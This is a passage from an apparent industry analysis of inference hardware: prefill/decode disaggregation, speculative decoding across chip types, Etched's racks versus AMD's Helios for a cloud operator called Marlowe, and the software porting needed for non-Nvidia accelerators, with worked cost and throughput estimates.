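The most thorough way to exploit these differences is to run prefill on one type of chip and decode on another. In 2023 and 2024, two research systems, Splitwise and DistServe, established the approach of running each phase in its own pool of machines, with fast links between the pools. Mélange, also from 2024, kept both phases of each request together and chose a mix of GPU types based on the length and number of requests and the response time they needed. Separate pools for prefill and decode have since become standard practice, often with the same chip in both. Even with identical chips, separate pools prevent a long prompt from interrupting the answers that other users are receiving.

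Wang and colleagues tested splitting the work between different GPUs in two distant data centres. H100s handled prefill, while H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed but more memory and bandwidth, did most of the decoding. A single data centre with 88 H100 servers handled 9.0 requests per second on DeepSeek-V4-pro, a large mixture-of-experts model. The split system, with 43 H100 servers and 32 H200 servers, handled 11.5 requests per second at a slightly lower cost, so it served 32% to 37.5% more requests per unit of cost.

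But the experiment had no baseline made up entirely of H200s. By the paper's prices, an H200 server costs 20% to 30% more than an H100 server. Replacing the 40 H100 servers that did prefill with 40 H200 servers would make all 72 servers H200s. If that fleet also handled 11.5 requests per second, it would handle 20% to 30% more requests than the H100 baseline for the same cost. Most of the published gain may therefore come from using a better GPU for decode, and a smaller part from mixing the two GPUs. Both GPUs are also Nvidia's, so the test did not involve making different companies' software work together.

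Distance also causes delays, because once prefill ends, the system has to send the KV cache to the machine that will write the answer. Wang and colleagues tested a 20-gigabit line carrying 80 requests per second. Half of the transfers finished within a quarter of a second, but the slowest 1% took almost 19 seconds or longer, mainly because those requests had little text already cached at the other end. To shorten the wait, the researchers placed a few extra GPUs beside the prefill machines to begin the answer while the cache was travelling. With these, 90% of requests got their first token within 9.8 seconds, down from 18.3. That wait is acceptable for an agent running overnight but too long for a voice assistant.

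Newer models make such transfers easier. For 64,000 tokens, the dense model in the example has a 10.5-gigabyte cache, which would take 3.4 seconds to cross an otherwise empty 25-gigabit link. DeepSeek-V4-pro compresses its cache to about 0.3 gigabytes, which would take a tenth of a second.

Less evidence supports splitting work between different makers' chips. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) estimated the effect of running prefill on Nvidia's A100 and decode on a rack of Groq chips. The split was faster than the A100 alone for most practical workloads, even with a 25-gigabit link, though for some requests the transfer took more time than the faster decode saved. The model was Llama2-7B, which is small by current standards, and the result may not hold for models a hundred times larger. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System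 for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) describes a working split across GPUs from different vendors, which needed a separate software module to make one vendor's data usable on the other's hardware.

Designers of new chips can avoid some of this work. *SPAD* (2025) proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, both derived from the same design, and argues that programmers would mostly need to adjust settings rather than write two versions of their software. This wouldn't help with Etched's and AMD's chips, which have little in common.

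Some companies divide decode itself, running attention on one set of chips and the feed-forward step on another. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has reported doing this on nearly 10,000 GPUs. Nvidia already sells a platform, Vera Rubin, that runs decode's attention step on Rubin GPUs and its experts on Groq chips, so it accepts that one type of chip doesn't suit every part of inference. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) proposes splitting both prefill and decode this way, using four pools of chips.

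Hadidi estimated whether splitting decode between an attention pool and a feed-forward pool yields more useful output per kilowatt, and found no reliable advantage. Most of the estimates favoured the simpler arrangement, with one pool for prefill and one for decode. Splitting decode makes each token cross between the two pools twice per mixture-of-experts layer, or 116 times in DeepSeek-V3. The largest gain from splitting came from fitting one more prefill machine into the power budget; decoding itself was no more efficient. The results come from calculations, some of them about chips not yet on sale. Hadidi wrote the paper independently but worked for part of that time at d-Matrix, which makes inference chips.

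### Drafting on one chip and checking on another

The largest published gain from mixed hardware comes from speculative decoding. A small "draft" model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. This works because the chip loads the large model's weights only once for the whole set of guesses, much as it does for a batch of users. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source inference program, tested the method on AMD GPUs and found that the benefit varied with the models, the task, the number of tokens drafted and how many the large model accepted.

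Drafting needs memory bandwidth, while checking depends more on arithmetic, so the two steps can suit different chips. Gimlet Labs, a startup that runs AI across several makers' hardware, put a draft model with 1.6 billion weights on d-Matrix's Corsair accelerator and left prefill and checking on GPUs. Gimlet told Cerebral Valley in an interview that Corsair has about 20 times the memory bandwidth of a high-end GPU. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the large model, requests finished two to five times faster in settings tuned for quick response, and up to ten times faster in settings tuned for energy use. The baseline ran the same drafting method entirely on GPUs with the same power, so these gains exclude the speedup from speculative decoding itself.

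The choice of models probably helped, because gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 117 billion weights for each token, so the draft model's work takes up a large part of the total time. In the dense 70-billion-weight example, drafting four tokens at 8 bits would mean reading 6.4 gigabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes for the check. Even an instant drafting chip would then save less than a tenth of the time, unless the operator could use it to draft many more tokens. Gimlet also has a commercial interest in the result. d-Matrix (2026) announced in March that Gimlet was adding Corsair to its cloud, and promised the tenfold figure, the top of the range, in its headline.

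### What Marlowe has described

An operator can use several makers' chips without splitting any request between them. It can fill each site with one type of accelerator, or put several types in one building and send each whole request to the most suitable type. Marlowe's two announced sites would each use one type. According to Peddie, Marlowe's software would route requests based on the model's architecture, the numerical precision, the memory required, the length of the text and the target response time. No published account describes Marlowe splitting a request between chip types, so the gains that Wang and colleagues and Gimlet reported are not evidence of how its first two sites will perform.

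Routing whole requests is much easier than splitting them. The text of a 64,000-token request takes up roughly a quarter of a megabyte, about one forty-thousandth the size of the dense model's KV cache, so Marlowe could send it to a distant site with little delay. But while the software can measure the prompt when a request arrives, it can only estimate the length of the answer, and a bad estimate could send a long decoding job to a machine better suited to prefill. A follow-up request should also go to the site that already holds its cache. If Marlowe moved a coding agent from Etched's machines to AMD's partway through its work, the AMD machines would have to process the whole text again.

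At the Etched site, the same accelerators will have to handle both prefill and decode. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) presents the company's systems as suitable for both, which would make this workable, but that suitability also weakens the case for mixing chips.

### The case for a uniform fleet

An operator with several types of chip may have the wrong ones when demand changes, whereas an operator with one type can move any machine to any job. Chip E from the study by Wang and colleagues provides a way to estimate the lost throughput. Suppose an H100 server could do either prefill or decode for one request per second, and a chip E server could do prefill for 0.81 or decode for 2.1. Assume also that every server costs the same and that transfers between them are free, which favours the mixed fleet. The table shows how many requests per second three servers could complete.

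| Three servers | Original demand | Answers become twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| All H100 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| All chip E | 1.75 | 1.37 |
| Two H100 for prefill, one chip E for decode | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| The same mix, with either chip free to do either job | 2.03 | 1.37 |

With the original demand, the mixed fleet beats three H100 servers by a third, but three chip E servers by only 14%. When answers double in length, the mixed fleet with fixed roles loses most of its lead over the H100s and falls well behind the three chip E servers. Its two H100 servers are idle almost half the time, waiting for the single decode server. *Cronus* (2025) describes the same problem in clusters of faster and slower GPUs, where the fast GPUs finish prefill and then periodically sit idle. If the operator lets the H100s help with decode, the mixed fleet matches the three chip E servers.

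Hadidi reached a similar result with a much more detailed model. Operators have to buy hardware before they know what future AI models will need. Committing early to both the hardware and its division of labour reduced useful output by a median of 36%, but reassigning the same machines cut the loss to 9%. Good software can therefore reduce the losses from an unsuitable mix of chips by changing what each chip does, which is encouraging for Marlowe because it plans to compete largely on its software. However, some reassignments wouldn't be possible unless the software supported every important model on every type of chip.

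Routing whole requests between specialised sites can also leave machines idle. Suppose coding work needs 100 racks by day and 40 at night, while document work needs 40 by day and 100 at night. A uniform fleet could serve both with 140 racks, but two specialised fleets that couldn't share work would need 200. Each specialised rack would have to produce about 43% more than a general one to break even on the number of racks. Marlowe's projected two- to threefold advantage would more than make up for that, but a 20% advantage from better matching wouldn't. Fewer extra racks would be needed if the two sites could take some of each other's work, and fewer still if both kinds of work peaked at the same hour.

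Marlowe reduces the risk at its first site by having one main customer with one main kind of work. It can study the coding company's requests before deciding how to split its machines between prefill and decode, and it can change the split later because the accelerators are all the same. If the customer has agreed to pay for the capacity around the clock, Marlowe also won't lose income when programmers go home. But it would be more exposed if the customer left, because Etched's chips can't switch to training as a GPU can, and the next tenant might have very different work.

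## The hardware Marlowe has chosen: Etched's clusters and AMD's Helios racks

Marlowe's first two sites both depend on new machines. Etched has published few specifications for its inference rack. AMD's Helios has a more familiar design, but the complete rack is also new.

### Etched's rack

Etched sells a finished, liquid-cooled rack with its own chips, circuit boards, cold plates, voltage regulators and links between chips. Gavin Uberti, the chief executive, has said each first-generation rack holds 32 chips. TSMC makes the chips on its N4P process, an improved version of its 5-nanometre technology that performs 11% better than the original, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched launches with $800M in funding* (2026).

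The first version of the chip worked, so Etched didn't have to wait months for a corrected one. Its engineers had a cluster running AI models within 40 days, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched*. Raghuram and Wang (2026), in *How to Win the Largest Market in AI*, put the industry norm for this stage at six to nine months. Both Sequoia and Raghuram and Wang's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, have invested in Etched. A quick start is good evidence that the chip basically works, but faults that appear once in a thousand hours take much longer to find.

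Etched bases its performance claims on two technologies. Low-voltage inference is meant to provide more arithmetic per watt, which mostly helps prefill, and cluster-scale memory is meant to speed up decode. The Next Web's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* describes a separate prefill chip. *Etched*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, describes the same rack handling both phases, which fits Etched's own description better.

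### Low-voltage inference

A chip's circuits use energy each time they switch, because switching charges and discharges tiny amounts of capacitance. The power this takes, called dynamic power, is roughly

dynamic power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × switching rate.

Etched says its math blocks, the circuits that multiply and add, run at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. Halving the voltage cuts dynamic power to about a quarter if the switching rate stays the same, as Hamid (2026) points out in *Etched*. Hamid is a partner at Kleiner Perkins, another Etched investor.

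The saving for a whole chip is smaller. A hypothetical chip might draw 1,000 watts, with 600 going to dynamic power in the math blocks and 400 to memory, links and everything else. Halving the math blocks' voltage would cut their power to 150 watts and the total to 550. The chip would do about 1.8 times as much work per joule, compared with four times for the math blocks alone.

Even that assumes the circuits can maintain their speed, but transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage. If the clock rate also had to halve, the math blocks would draw only 75 watts but do half the work. Restoring the original output would take twice as many blocks, so the lower power would require a larger area of silicon. Etched can free some of that area by leaving out circuits used only for training. It hasn't explained how the rest of the design works, though it claims several times the arithmetic capacity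 of rival chips of the same size.

Low voltage also leaves a smaller safety margin. A transistor switches properly only when its supply is comfortably above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, a chip running at 0.8 volts has 0.5 volts to spare, and a brief dip of 0.04 volts uses up 8% of that. At 0.4 volts, the same dip uses up 40%. Transistors also vary slightly across a chip and change with age. A circuit that switches too slowly can pass on a wrong number without stopping the machine, and the operator may notice only that the model's answers have got worse. Raising the voltage by 10% would restore some of the margin but increase the math blocks' dynamic power by 21%.

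Lower voltage also makes power harder to supply. At half the voltage, a chip needs twice the current to draw the same power, and the heat lost in the same supply wires grows with the square of the current. This is probably why Etched designs its own voltage regulators and power delivery instead of buying standard parts.

Etched says that the chip can run sparse models with a trillion weights at more than 80% of its peak arithmetic speed without slowing down to avoid overheating. It says other AI chips often run at less than half of their peak during sustained inference. But neither its June announcement nor its August one gives the chip's peak speed, so the 80% figure is hard to interpret. The figure must also come from prefill or very large batches, since a chip decoding for a few users spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Sachidananda, a partner at Radical Ventures, also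 links the technology to prefill-heavy work in the post *Investing in Etched*.

Faster arithmetic would help a coding company only modestly. In the earlier example, one step of a coding agent took 0.4 seconds of chip time for prefill and 0.6 for decode. A chip with four times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would cut the total from 1.0 seconds to 0.7. It would spend most of the remaining time reading memory.

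### Cluster-scale memory

Etched's rack combines HBM with SRAM (static random-access memory), the very fast on-chip memory that the Groq chips described in the previous section rely on. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so even a large chip can fit only a little of it.

Etched's links let each chip read the SRAM and HBM of the others. The operator can spread a model's weights and KV caches over the rack and keep the most urgently needed data in SRAM. According to Sachidananda, the combined SRAM is much larger than a modern GPU's.

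The links matter because chips that share a model have to exchange results, which adds a delay. If the dense 70-billion-weight model runs on 32 of the earlier imaginary chips, each reading 8 terabytes a second, together they can read the weights in 0.27 milliseconds. But the chips typically have to combine their results twice in each of the model's 80 layers, or 160 times for every token. If each exchange takes 4 microseconds, the exchanges add 0.64 milliseconds, more than twice the time spent reading the weights. A single user would get about 1,100 tokens per second. Cutting each exchange to 0.7 microseconds would raise that to about 2,600.

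Those two exchange times depend on a guess about the unit in a published comparison. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Etched's links finish some communication tasks in 700 milliseconds, compared with 4,000 for rival chips. Milliseconds can't be right for exchanges like these, because at 700 milliseconds each the example model would need almost two minutes to write one token. The figures above assume that the unit should have been nanoseconds.

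Fast links help most when a few users want very quick answers. With a large batch, the chips spend longer reading KV caches, so the links' fixed delay becomes a small part of each step.

The number of agents an Etched rack can serve at once is harder to estimate because it depends on the capacity and speed of each chip's HBM. Etched gave neither figure in June or August. Sharing memory between chips makes it easier to use all of the rack's memory but doesn't increase the total.

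### Is this the chip Etched called Sohu?

Etched became widely known in June 2024, when it announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers, the family of models built from the attention and feed-forward steps described earlier. Nearly all large language models were transformers then, and Etched argued that a chip running only one algorithm could omit most of the circuits that control a program's flow and use the space for arithmetic. It claimed that Sohu would use over 90% of its arithmetic capacity, compared with about 30% for a GPU.

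Its benchmarks used Llama-3 70B, a dense model, with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. Those lengths are fairly close to the voice reply in the earlier example, but far shorter than a coding agent's 64,000 tokens of context. The figures for Nvidia's GB200 system, which was unreleased at the time, were estimates.

In *breaking down Etched's Sohu*, wafer concluded that the chip had separate arrays of arithmetic circuits for attention and for the feed-forward step, with the whole sequence of transformer operations fixed in hardware. Such a chip could hardly run a model that performed other operations between those steps.

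The 2026 chip is almost certainly a different design from Sohu. Etched (2026) says its clusters already run non-transformer models, which the 2024 Sohu could not do by the company's own description. Raghuram and Wang write that the product is "not a transformer-only machine", and Deutscher reports that Etched moved from chips for specific models to accelerators for several kinds. Etched's June and August announcements don't use the Sohu name, although Forkast and some coverage of Marlowe still do. Parts of the earlier design may have survived, but Sohu's limits and speed claims can't be assumed to apply to the racks Marlowe is buying.

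### The remaining bet on transformers

Sacra still lists dependence on transformers among Etched's risks, because the company balanced its arithmetic, memory and links for transformers. The evidence that the chip can run other kinds of model comes from Etched and its investors. Sacra names Mamba, a non-transformer design, among the models used to check the system, and Sequoia also mentions Mamba. However, a chip that runs a model correctly may still run it too slowly to justify the electricity.

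Etched hasn't published enough about the chip to identify every change in model design that would hurt it, but some can be inferred from what the new models would require.

| Change in model design | What the hardware must do | Possible trouble for Etched |
|---|---|---|
| State-space layers, as in Mamba, replace attention | Update a fixed-size summary of the text instead of reading a growing KV cache | Much of the work is small, number-by-number updates, so large arrays for matrix multiplication are often idle, and a big shared memory is worth less |
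| Attention looks up only selected earlier tokens | Rank the earlier tokens, then fetch scattered pieces of the cache | Schedules worked out in advance for regular reads fit badly |
| A new number format for weights | Multiply numbers in that format directly | If the math blocks lack the format, the chip must convert the weights to a larger one, losing speed and possibly memory |
| Models that adjust their weights while in use | Compute how each weight should change and store the results | Etched may have removed circuits or software that this needs |

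The table omits mixture-of-experts models because they are transformers, and Etched designed for them. But they put a heavy load on the links, so they will be a good test of cluster-scale memory.

A GPU would have trouble with some of these changes too, because its fastest circuits also multiply matrices in a fixed set of number formats. But a GPU also has many programmable units that can take over unfamiliar operations, usually at a lower speed, and many programmers write for it. Etched's chip may have fewer such units. Having fewer was the central idea of the company's 2024 design, and the main technical unknown is how far Etched has since reversed that approach.

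Etched's investors disagree, perhaps unintentionally, about how stable models are. Raghuram and Wang argue that specialised hardware is worthwhile once a type of workload becomes very large and its structure stabilises, as happened with graphics and network traffic. Sequoia writes that models change every few weeks and that "attention gets reinvented". Both can be right if new models keep using operations the chip handles well. Matrix multiplication still makes up most of the arithmetic in nearly every current model design, so a sudden change that makes the chip useless seems unlikely to me.

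A gradual loss of its advantage is more plausible and would still hurt Marlowe, which has to earn back the cost of the racks over several years.

### Etched's money, contracts and deliveries

Investors valued Etched at $5 billion in December 2025, $10.3 billion on 23 July 2026 and $21 billion on 18 August. The August round raised $700 million, as Axios (2026) also reported, and brought the total to $1.9 billion. Deutscher writes that Nvidia backed the July round, but Sequoia, which led that round, doesn't name Nvidia among the investors.

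Etched's valuation has grown more visibly than its order book. The company claimed $1 billion in customer contracts in June and "more than $1B" in August. In July, eWEEK's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) noted that Etched had not named customers, disclosed contract terms or released independent benchmarks. Some of the contracts are with cloud companies, so Marlowe's order could be among them.

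The first rack went to Jane Street, a trading firm, in July. Jane Street was already an investor and led the August funding round, so its purchase is weaker evidence of demand than an order from a company with no stake in Etched. It does have the skill to judge the machine, and in trading a wrong or late answer costs money. Jane Street said publicly that it was "pleased with the early results" and had a rack running in its data centre. Etched and Hamid go further and describe the rack as in production.

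Etched has also built a 2-megawatt cluster at its San Jose headquarters, where prospective customers test the chips. Raghuram and Wang wrote in July that a 10-megawatt site was being set up, and Sacra describes a validation laboratory of the same size. Marlowe's first site would use "tens of megawatts". Even at around 20, it would be twice the size of the 10-megawatt site and ten times the size of the San Jose cluster. Etched would have to go from delivering one rack to a customer in July to filling much of a data centre in December. Uberti said "our next one will be much faster" than the first rack, which took three years.

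### AMD's Helios

Helios packs 72 MI455X GPUs into one wide rack, with four in each of 18 trays, according to ServerNews' *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (2026). EPYC processors with up to 256 cores prepare the work and run ordinary programs, such as a coding agent's tests. Each rack costs $5 million to $5.5 million, according to Mujtaba's *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (2026).

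The GPUs have a total of 31 terabytes of memory, or about 430 gigabytes each, and all of it is HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. AMD's advance specifications listed a memory bandwidth of 19.6 terabytes per second for each MI455X, or about 1.4 petabytes per second for the rack.

This much memory suits the coding agent in the earlier example. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, one MI455X would have room for the caches of 34 agents:

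(430 − 70) ÷ 10.5 ≈ 34.

The imaginary chip had room for 12 agents, and Nvidia's Rubin, with nearly 300 gigabytes of memory, would have room for about 20. At its rated bandwidth, the MI455X would generate a total of about 1,560 tokens per second for those 34 agents, roughly three times the imaginary chip's total. Real software would fall short of that rate, and the extra memory would be less valuable for a model with compressed caches.

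AMD has since added a version with less memory, the MI450X. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, says it keeps the rack's throughput. Such a GPU could be easier to supply while HBM is scarce, and would suit prefill or small models. A coding agent that depends on long caches would lose some of the benefit of Helios.

The Helios rack's power draw is less certain. Nvidia's racks with 72 Blackwell GPUs use roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts, and a rack of newer, faster GPUs probably uses more. If each Helios rack used 200 kilowatts, a 50-megawatt site would hold 250 racks, or 18,000 GPUs, with no power set aside for cooling.

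### How the GPUs in a Helios rack communicate

Helios uses UALink, an open standard that lets one accelerator read and write another's memory directly. The first systems send UALink messages over Ethernet, the usual networking technology in data centres. Shilov (2026) warns in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that this could hold back performance. Wrapping each message for Ethernet adds data and can add delay.

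This delay matters more when each user needs tokens faster. If the wrapping added one microsecond to each exchange, a mixture-of-experts model with 116 exchanges per token would lose about 0.12 milliseconds. That is 0.5% of a 25-millisecond step, which is typical for the busy chips in the earlier examples. For a user who wanted 1,000 tokens per second, it would be 12% of the one millisecond available for each token. Helios therefore looks better suited to serving many agents at a moderate speed than a few at the highest speed, at least until AMD changes the network.

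Ethernet also brings in more suppliers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) plans to build Helios racks with a switch from its Juniper business, designed with Broadcom, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*. This may explain Broadcom's role at Marlowe. AMD's Pensando parts connect racks to the wider network, while a Broadcom-designed switch can connect the GPUs inside a rack. Marlowe could be working with Broadcom on its AMD racks or on the network that links them, but it has not said which.

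### When Helios will arrive

At the July launch, AMD claimed to have the world's fastest GPU and best rack-scale AI hardware (Killian, 2026, *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More*). A simpler claim matters more to Marlowe: that the finished rack would make large installations less complicated to set up (Chen, 2026, *AMD unveils Helios rack-scale AI platform to target hyperscale buildouts*).

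AMD also said that Helios was in full production and would start shipping by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). OpenAI planned to begin installing the racks at very large scale in late 2026 and speed up through 2027. Sacra reports that Microsoft has committed to using Helios in its Azure cloud.

On 2 December, with four weeks left in the year, EconoTimes still described HPE's Helios racks as scheduled for launch in 2026. So one of the companies meant to be early with Helios was still preparing to ship more than four months after AMD announced full production. This doesn't show that AMD missed its September date, because HPE's version has its own switch and schedule.

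Marlowe's AMD site is due in the second quarter of 2027, which leaves some room for delays. But Marlowe will be ordering while OpenAI and Microsoft are taking far larger deliveries, and AMD has good reason to supply them first if production falls behind.

### Comparing the two

| | Etched's first rack | AMD's Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per rack | 32 | 72 |
| Memory | HBM and SRAM, shared between chips; capacity not given at launch | 31 terabytes of HBM4 |
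| Links inside the rack | Etched's own | UALink over Ethernet at first |
| Can it train models? | No | Yes |
| First deliveries | One rack to Jane Street, July 2026 | Due by the end of September 2026 |
| Other companies that can build the rack | None announced | HPE, among others |

AMD's system is easier to program for new work. Developers have used earlier AMD GPUs for years, so Marlowe can hire people who know the ROCm software, although it has gaps. Almost nobody outside Etched and its first customers has programmed an Etched chip. Marlowe will depend on Etched's engineers whenever a new model needs an operation that the existing software doesn't cover.

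AMD is also more mature than Etched, though by less than its size might suggest. It has made data-centre GPUs for several generations, but the rack, its internal network and the MI455X are all new at once. A fault in the network links could keep 72 working GPUs from operating as one machine. Etched has the same problem, with less experience and fewer machines in use to learn from.

The comparison is less one-sided on supplier risk. AMD is very unlikely to fail, and several companies can repair or replace its racks. Etched has enough money to survive a bad year, but if it dropped its first product in favour of the next, Marlowe would have racks full of custom parts that nobody else makes. Etched says it is already developing three generations of hardware in parallel. Losing Marlowe's business would barely affect AMD, but a site of 20 megawatts or more would make Marlowe one of Etched's most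 important customers, so Etched would have a strong reason to send engineers when something broke.

Sacra sees another threat to Etched in AMD's partnership with Cerebras, which makes very large chips with fast on-chip memory. The two companies split prefill and decode between their machines. If that works well, Marlowe could pair its AMD racks with Cerebras hardware and get fast decode without Etched.

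It is uncertain how well the hardware fits Marlowe's customers. Etched's fast links should suit a coding company whose programmers wait for each answer. If the company runs thousands of agents in the background, the large memory of Helios might serve it better. Marlowe may have matched this customer to Etched after studying its requests, or only because the Etched site would open first. For a business with many models, including some it trains or adjusts itself, Helios is the safer choice.

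### If a supplier is late or falls short

If Etched delivered late, Marlowe would have little hardware to put in the hall. Helios racks would be hard to substitute because they need different power and cooling connections, and a busy production schedule would make them difficult to get early. Marlowe could rent GPUs from another cloud to keep the coding company supplied, probably at a loss. A delay of a few weeks would be embarrassing, but if it lasted into the spring, Marlowe would be paying for the building and its staff without the income it needs to persuade lenders to back further sites.

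Racks that arrive on time but run slowly could be worse than late ones. At half the expected tokens per joule, a site already using all its power would produce half as many tokens as planned, and adding racks wouldn't help. If the customer pays per token, Marlowe's income halves while its equipment costs stay the same. If the customer rents whole racks by the month, the customer bears the loss at first and will want a lower price at renewal. Marlowe hasn't disclosed which kind of contract it signed. Better software might recover much of the shortfall within months. Errors caused by running at too low a voltage would be harder to fix, since the obvious remedy, raising the voltage, uses more power.

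Marlowe has more fallback options at the AMD site. If Helios is late, Marlowe could buy AMD's earlier GPUs in ordinary servers, which would be less efficient but run much of the same software. If the links inside the rack perform poorly, it could avoid most of the traffic between GPUs by serving models that fit on one GPU or a few, and many models fit in the 430 gigabytes of memory on each GPU. It could also rent the machines out for training, though a slow network would lower their value for that too.

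The two sites don't share an accelerator supplier, so a fault in Etched's chips wouldn't stop the AMD racks. A worse shortage of high-bandwidth memory could delay both sites. If the Etched site fails before the AMD site opens, Marlowe will have to ask investors for more money with no working data centre to show them.

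## The software work a non-Nvidia chip needs

Even working racks delivered on time by Etched and AMD can't serve a model until engineers have written or adapted a good deal of software. Nexithon Technologies quotes Lewis as saying that you can't take a new chip, "plug it in and expect it to produce tokens". Marlowe expects customers to pay for this work, so a small company must be able to do it, but it must be hard enough that others won't do it themselves.

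### The underused chips at Microsoft

Peddie reports that the founders blame the underuse of Microsoft's non-Nvidia chips on engineers who optimised software for Nvidia first. They are probably right about the processors that couldn't run new models, since most accelerators can do the arithmetic a transformer needs. The cause is harder to identify for chips that merely ran slowly, and the founders haven't named the underused chips or published figures for how idle they were.

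Microsoft's engineers may have had good reason to put Nvidia first. Suppose a company owns 9,000 Nvidia GPUs and 1,000 equally capable chips from another maker that run at half their potential speed. Software that makes the Nvidia GPUs 6% faster adds the equivalent of 540 GPUs, while doubling the speed of the other chips adds the equivalent of only 500. The other chips would stay underused even if the engineers knew how to improve them. Every accelerator at Marlowe's first site will come from Etched, so its engineers won't face that choice.

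Microsoft has since committed to making its own Maia accelerators the main inference system for its products from 2027, on a scale of several gigawatts, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Microsoft would be unlikely to plan this if it expected trouble running new models on Maia, so the decision supports the founders' view that enough engineering can fix the problem. But Microsoft designs Maia itself and can assign far more people to it than the 30 or so who work at Marlowe. The newest version, Maia 300, may also be a better chip than the ones the founders remember.

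### What CUDA provides

CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, includes a version of the C++ programming language for GPUs, a compiler that turns programs into the chip's instructions, and large libraries of ready-made kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as attention, on one type of chip. CUDA also has tools for finding errors and measuring which kernels take the most time.

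Nvidia has worked on CUDA for nearly two decades. The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia’s tightest grip on AI* explains that the main frameworks for building AI models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, sit on top of it. A developer can write a model in Python and run it on an Nvidia GPU without looking at a kernel. Most developers do this, so a new model usually works on Nvidia's chips the day it is released, while the work to support other chips often starts that day.

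AMD's counterpart to CUDA, ROCm, has most of the same parts. Its programming language, HIP, resembles CUDA so closely that AMD's tools can translate much existing code automatically. The translated program may still run slowly, because the original programmer chose its settings to suit an Nvidia GPU's memory and circuits. Etched has no such existing code to translate and has to build the software for its chip largely by itself.

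### Getting a new model to run

Suppose a developer releases a mixture-of-experts model and Marlowe's coding customer wants it on a chip that has never run it. Engineers would start with the framework. The model's Python code calls operations such as multiplying matrices or finding the eight largest numbers, and the chip needs its own version of each. If one is missing, the program either stops or sends the data to an ordinary processor for that operation and back. If the model has 60 layers that take 0.1 milliseconds each, a token takes 6 milliseconds. A 0.2-millisecond detour in every layer would raise that to 18 milliseconds, so a single missing operation would cut the speed to a third.

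The compiler translates the operations into the chip's instructions. A good compiler also merges neighbouring operations, so that the chip doesn't write a result to memory only to read it straight back. Some compilers plan every movement of data in advance, so they need to know the length of the text. Engineers then compile the model for a few fixed lengths and pad each request to fit. Padding a 1,100-token prompt to 2,048 tokens wastes 46% of the positions the chip processes.

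Specialists usually write the kernels for the heaviest operations, such as attention, by hand. Attention compares tokens with one another, and a full table of these comparisons for a 64,000-token prompt would have about 4 billion entries. At 16 bits each, they would fill 8 gigabytes, and a layer can need dozens of these tables. A fast kernel avoids storing the full table by working through small blocks that fit in on-chip memory and keeping running totals. The best block size differs between chips, so a kernel that is fast on one GPU can be slow on another.

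Expert layers are awkward because each expert receives a different number of tokens. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 256 experts per layer, a batch of 100 requests gives each expert about three tokens on average. If one chip held all the experts and started a separate kernel for each in turn, at 5 microseconds apiece, starting them would take 1.3 milliseconds per layer, or 74 milliseconds per token across 58 expert layers. That is several times as long as a typical decode step. A specialist would write one kernel that processes all the unequal groups together.

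A chip can also lose speed when its number formats don't match a model's. If a chip can't multiply a new model's 4-bit weights directly, storing them at 8 bits doubles the time it spends reading them. Engineers can avoid this by writing a kernel that converts the weights just before use, though the conversion adds arithmetic. A chip may also be fast in a format that few models use. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) lists a rated speed of 10.1 petaflops on 6-bit numbers for AMD's MI355X, the GPU generation before Helios, and 4.5 for Nvidia's B200. A customer whose model uses 8-bit weights gets almost none of that advantage.

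Engineers also need routines that combine the results of all the chips sharing a model. Nvidia supplies a library of such routines for the links between its own chips. A routine written for eight GPUs may leave many of the links idle in a rack of 32 or 72 accelerators. If an error in this code leaves one chip waiting for a message that another never sends, the whole group soon stops.

The serving engine is the program that receives requests, groups them into batches, assigns memory for their KV caches and returns the tokens. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang add new requests to a batch as old ones finish, so the batch can change at every step. These engines need separate code for each type of chip, and a missing feature in that code can matter more than a slow kernel. In the earlier example of a coding agent, reusing the previous step's cache cut prefill from 2.9 seconds to 0.4. If the engine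 couldn't reuse caches on a new chip, the chip would need about seven times the arithmetic speed to finish prefill in the same time.

Once the model runs, engineers have to check that its answers are as good as before. They can't require identical answers, because chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and so round differently, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. Engineers therefore compare the probabilities the model assigns to the next token on the old and new machines, then run a set of test tasks on both.

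Small losses in quality are hard to detect this way. If a model solves 70% of 500 coding tasks, chance alone can easily move its score by two percentage points. Detecting a one-point drop with reasonable confidence would take about 17,000 tasks on each machine. Some errors appear only when the text passes a certain length, so a test with short prompts would miss them.

Even good engineers need time to test reliability. If each accelerator fails once in five years on average, a site with 3,200 of them will have a failure about every 14 hours. The software has to detect each failure, move the affected requests to other machines and rebuild their caches. Engineers can cause some failures deliberately to test this, but they will find others only by running the site for weeks.

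Engineers can reuse much of the compiler, the communication routines and the engine code for every later model on the same chip. Kernels and number formats often need more work when a model has a new design, and engineers have to repeat the accuracy checks for every model. This work is easier for Marlowe's first site than for a general cloud, because the site's main customer may need only a few models.

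### AMD's software and HipKittens

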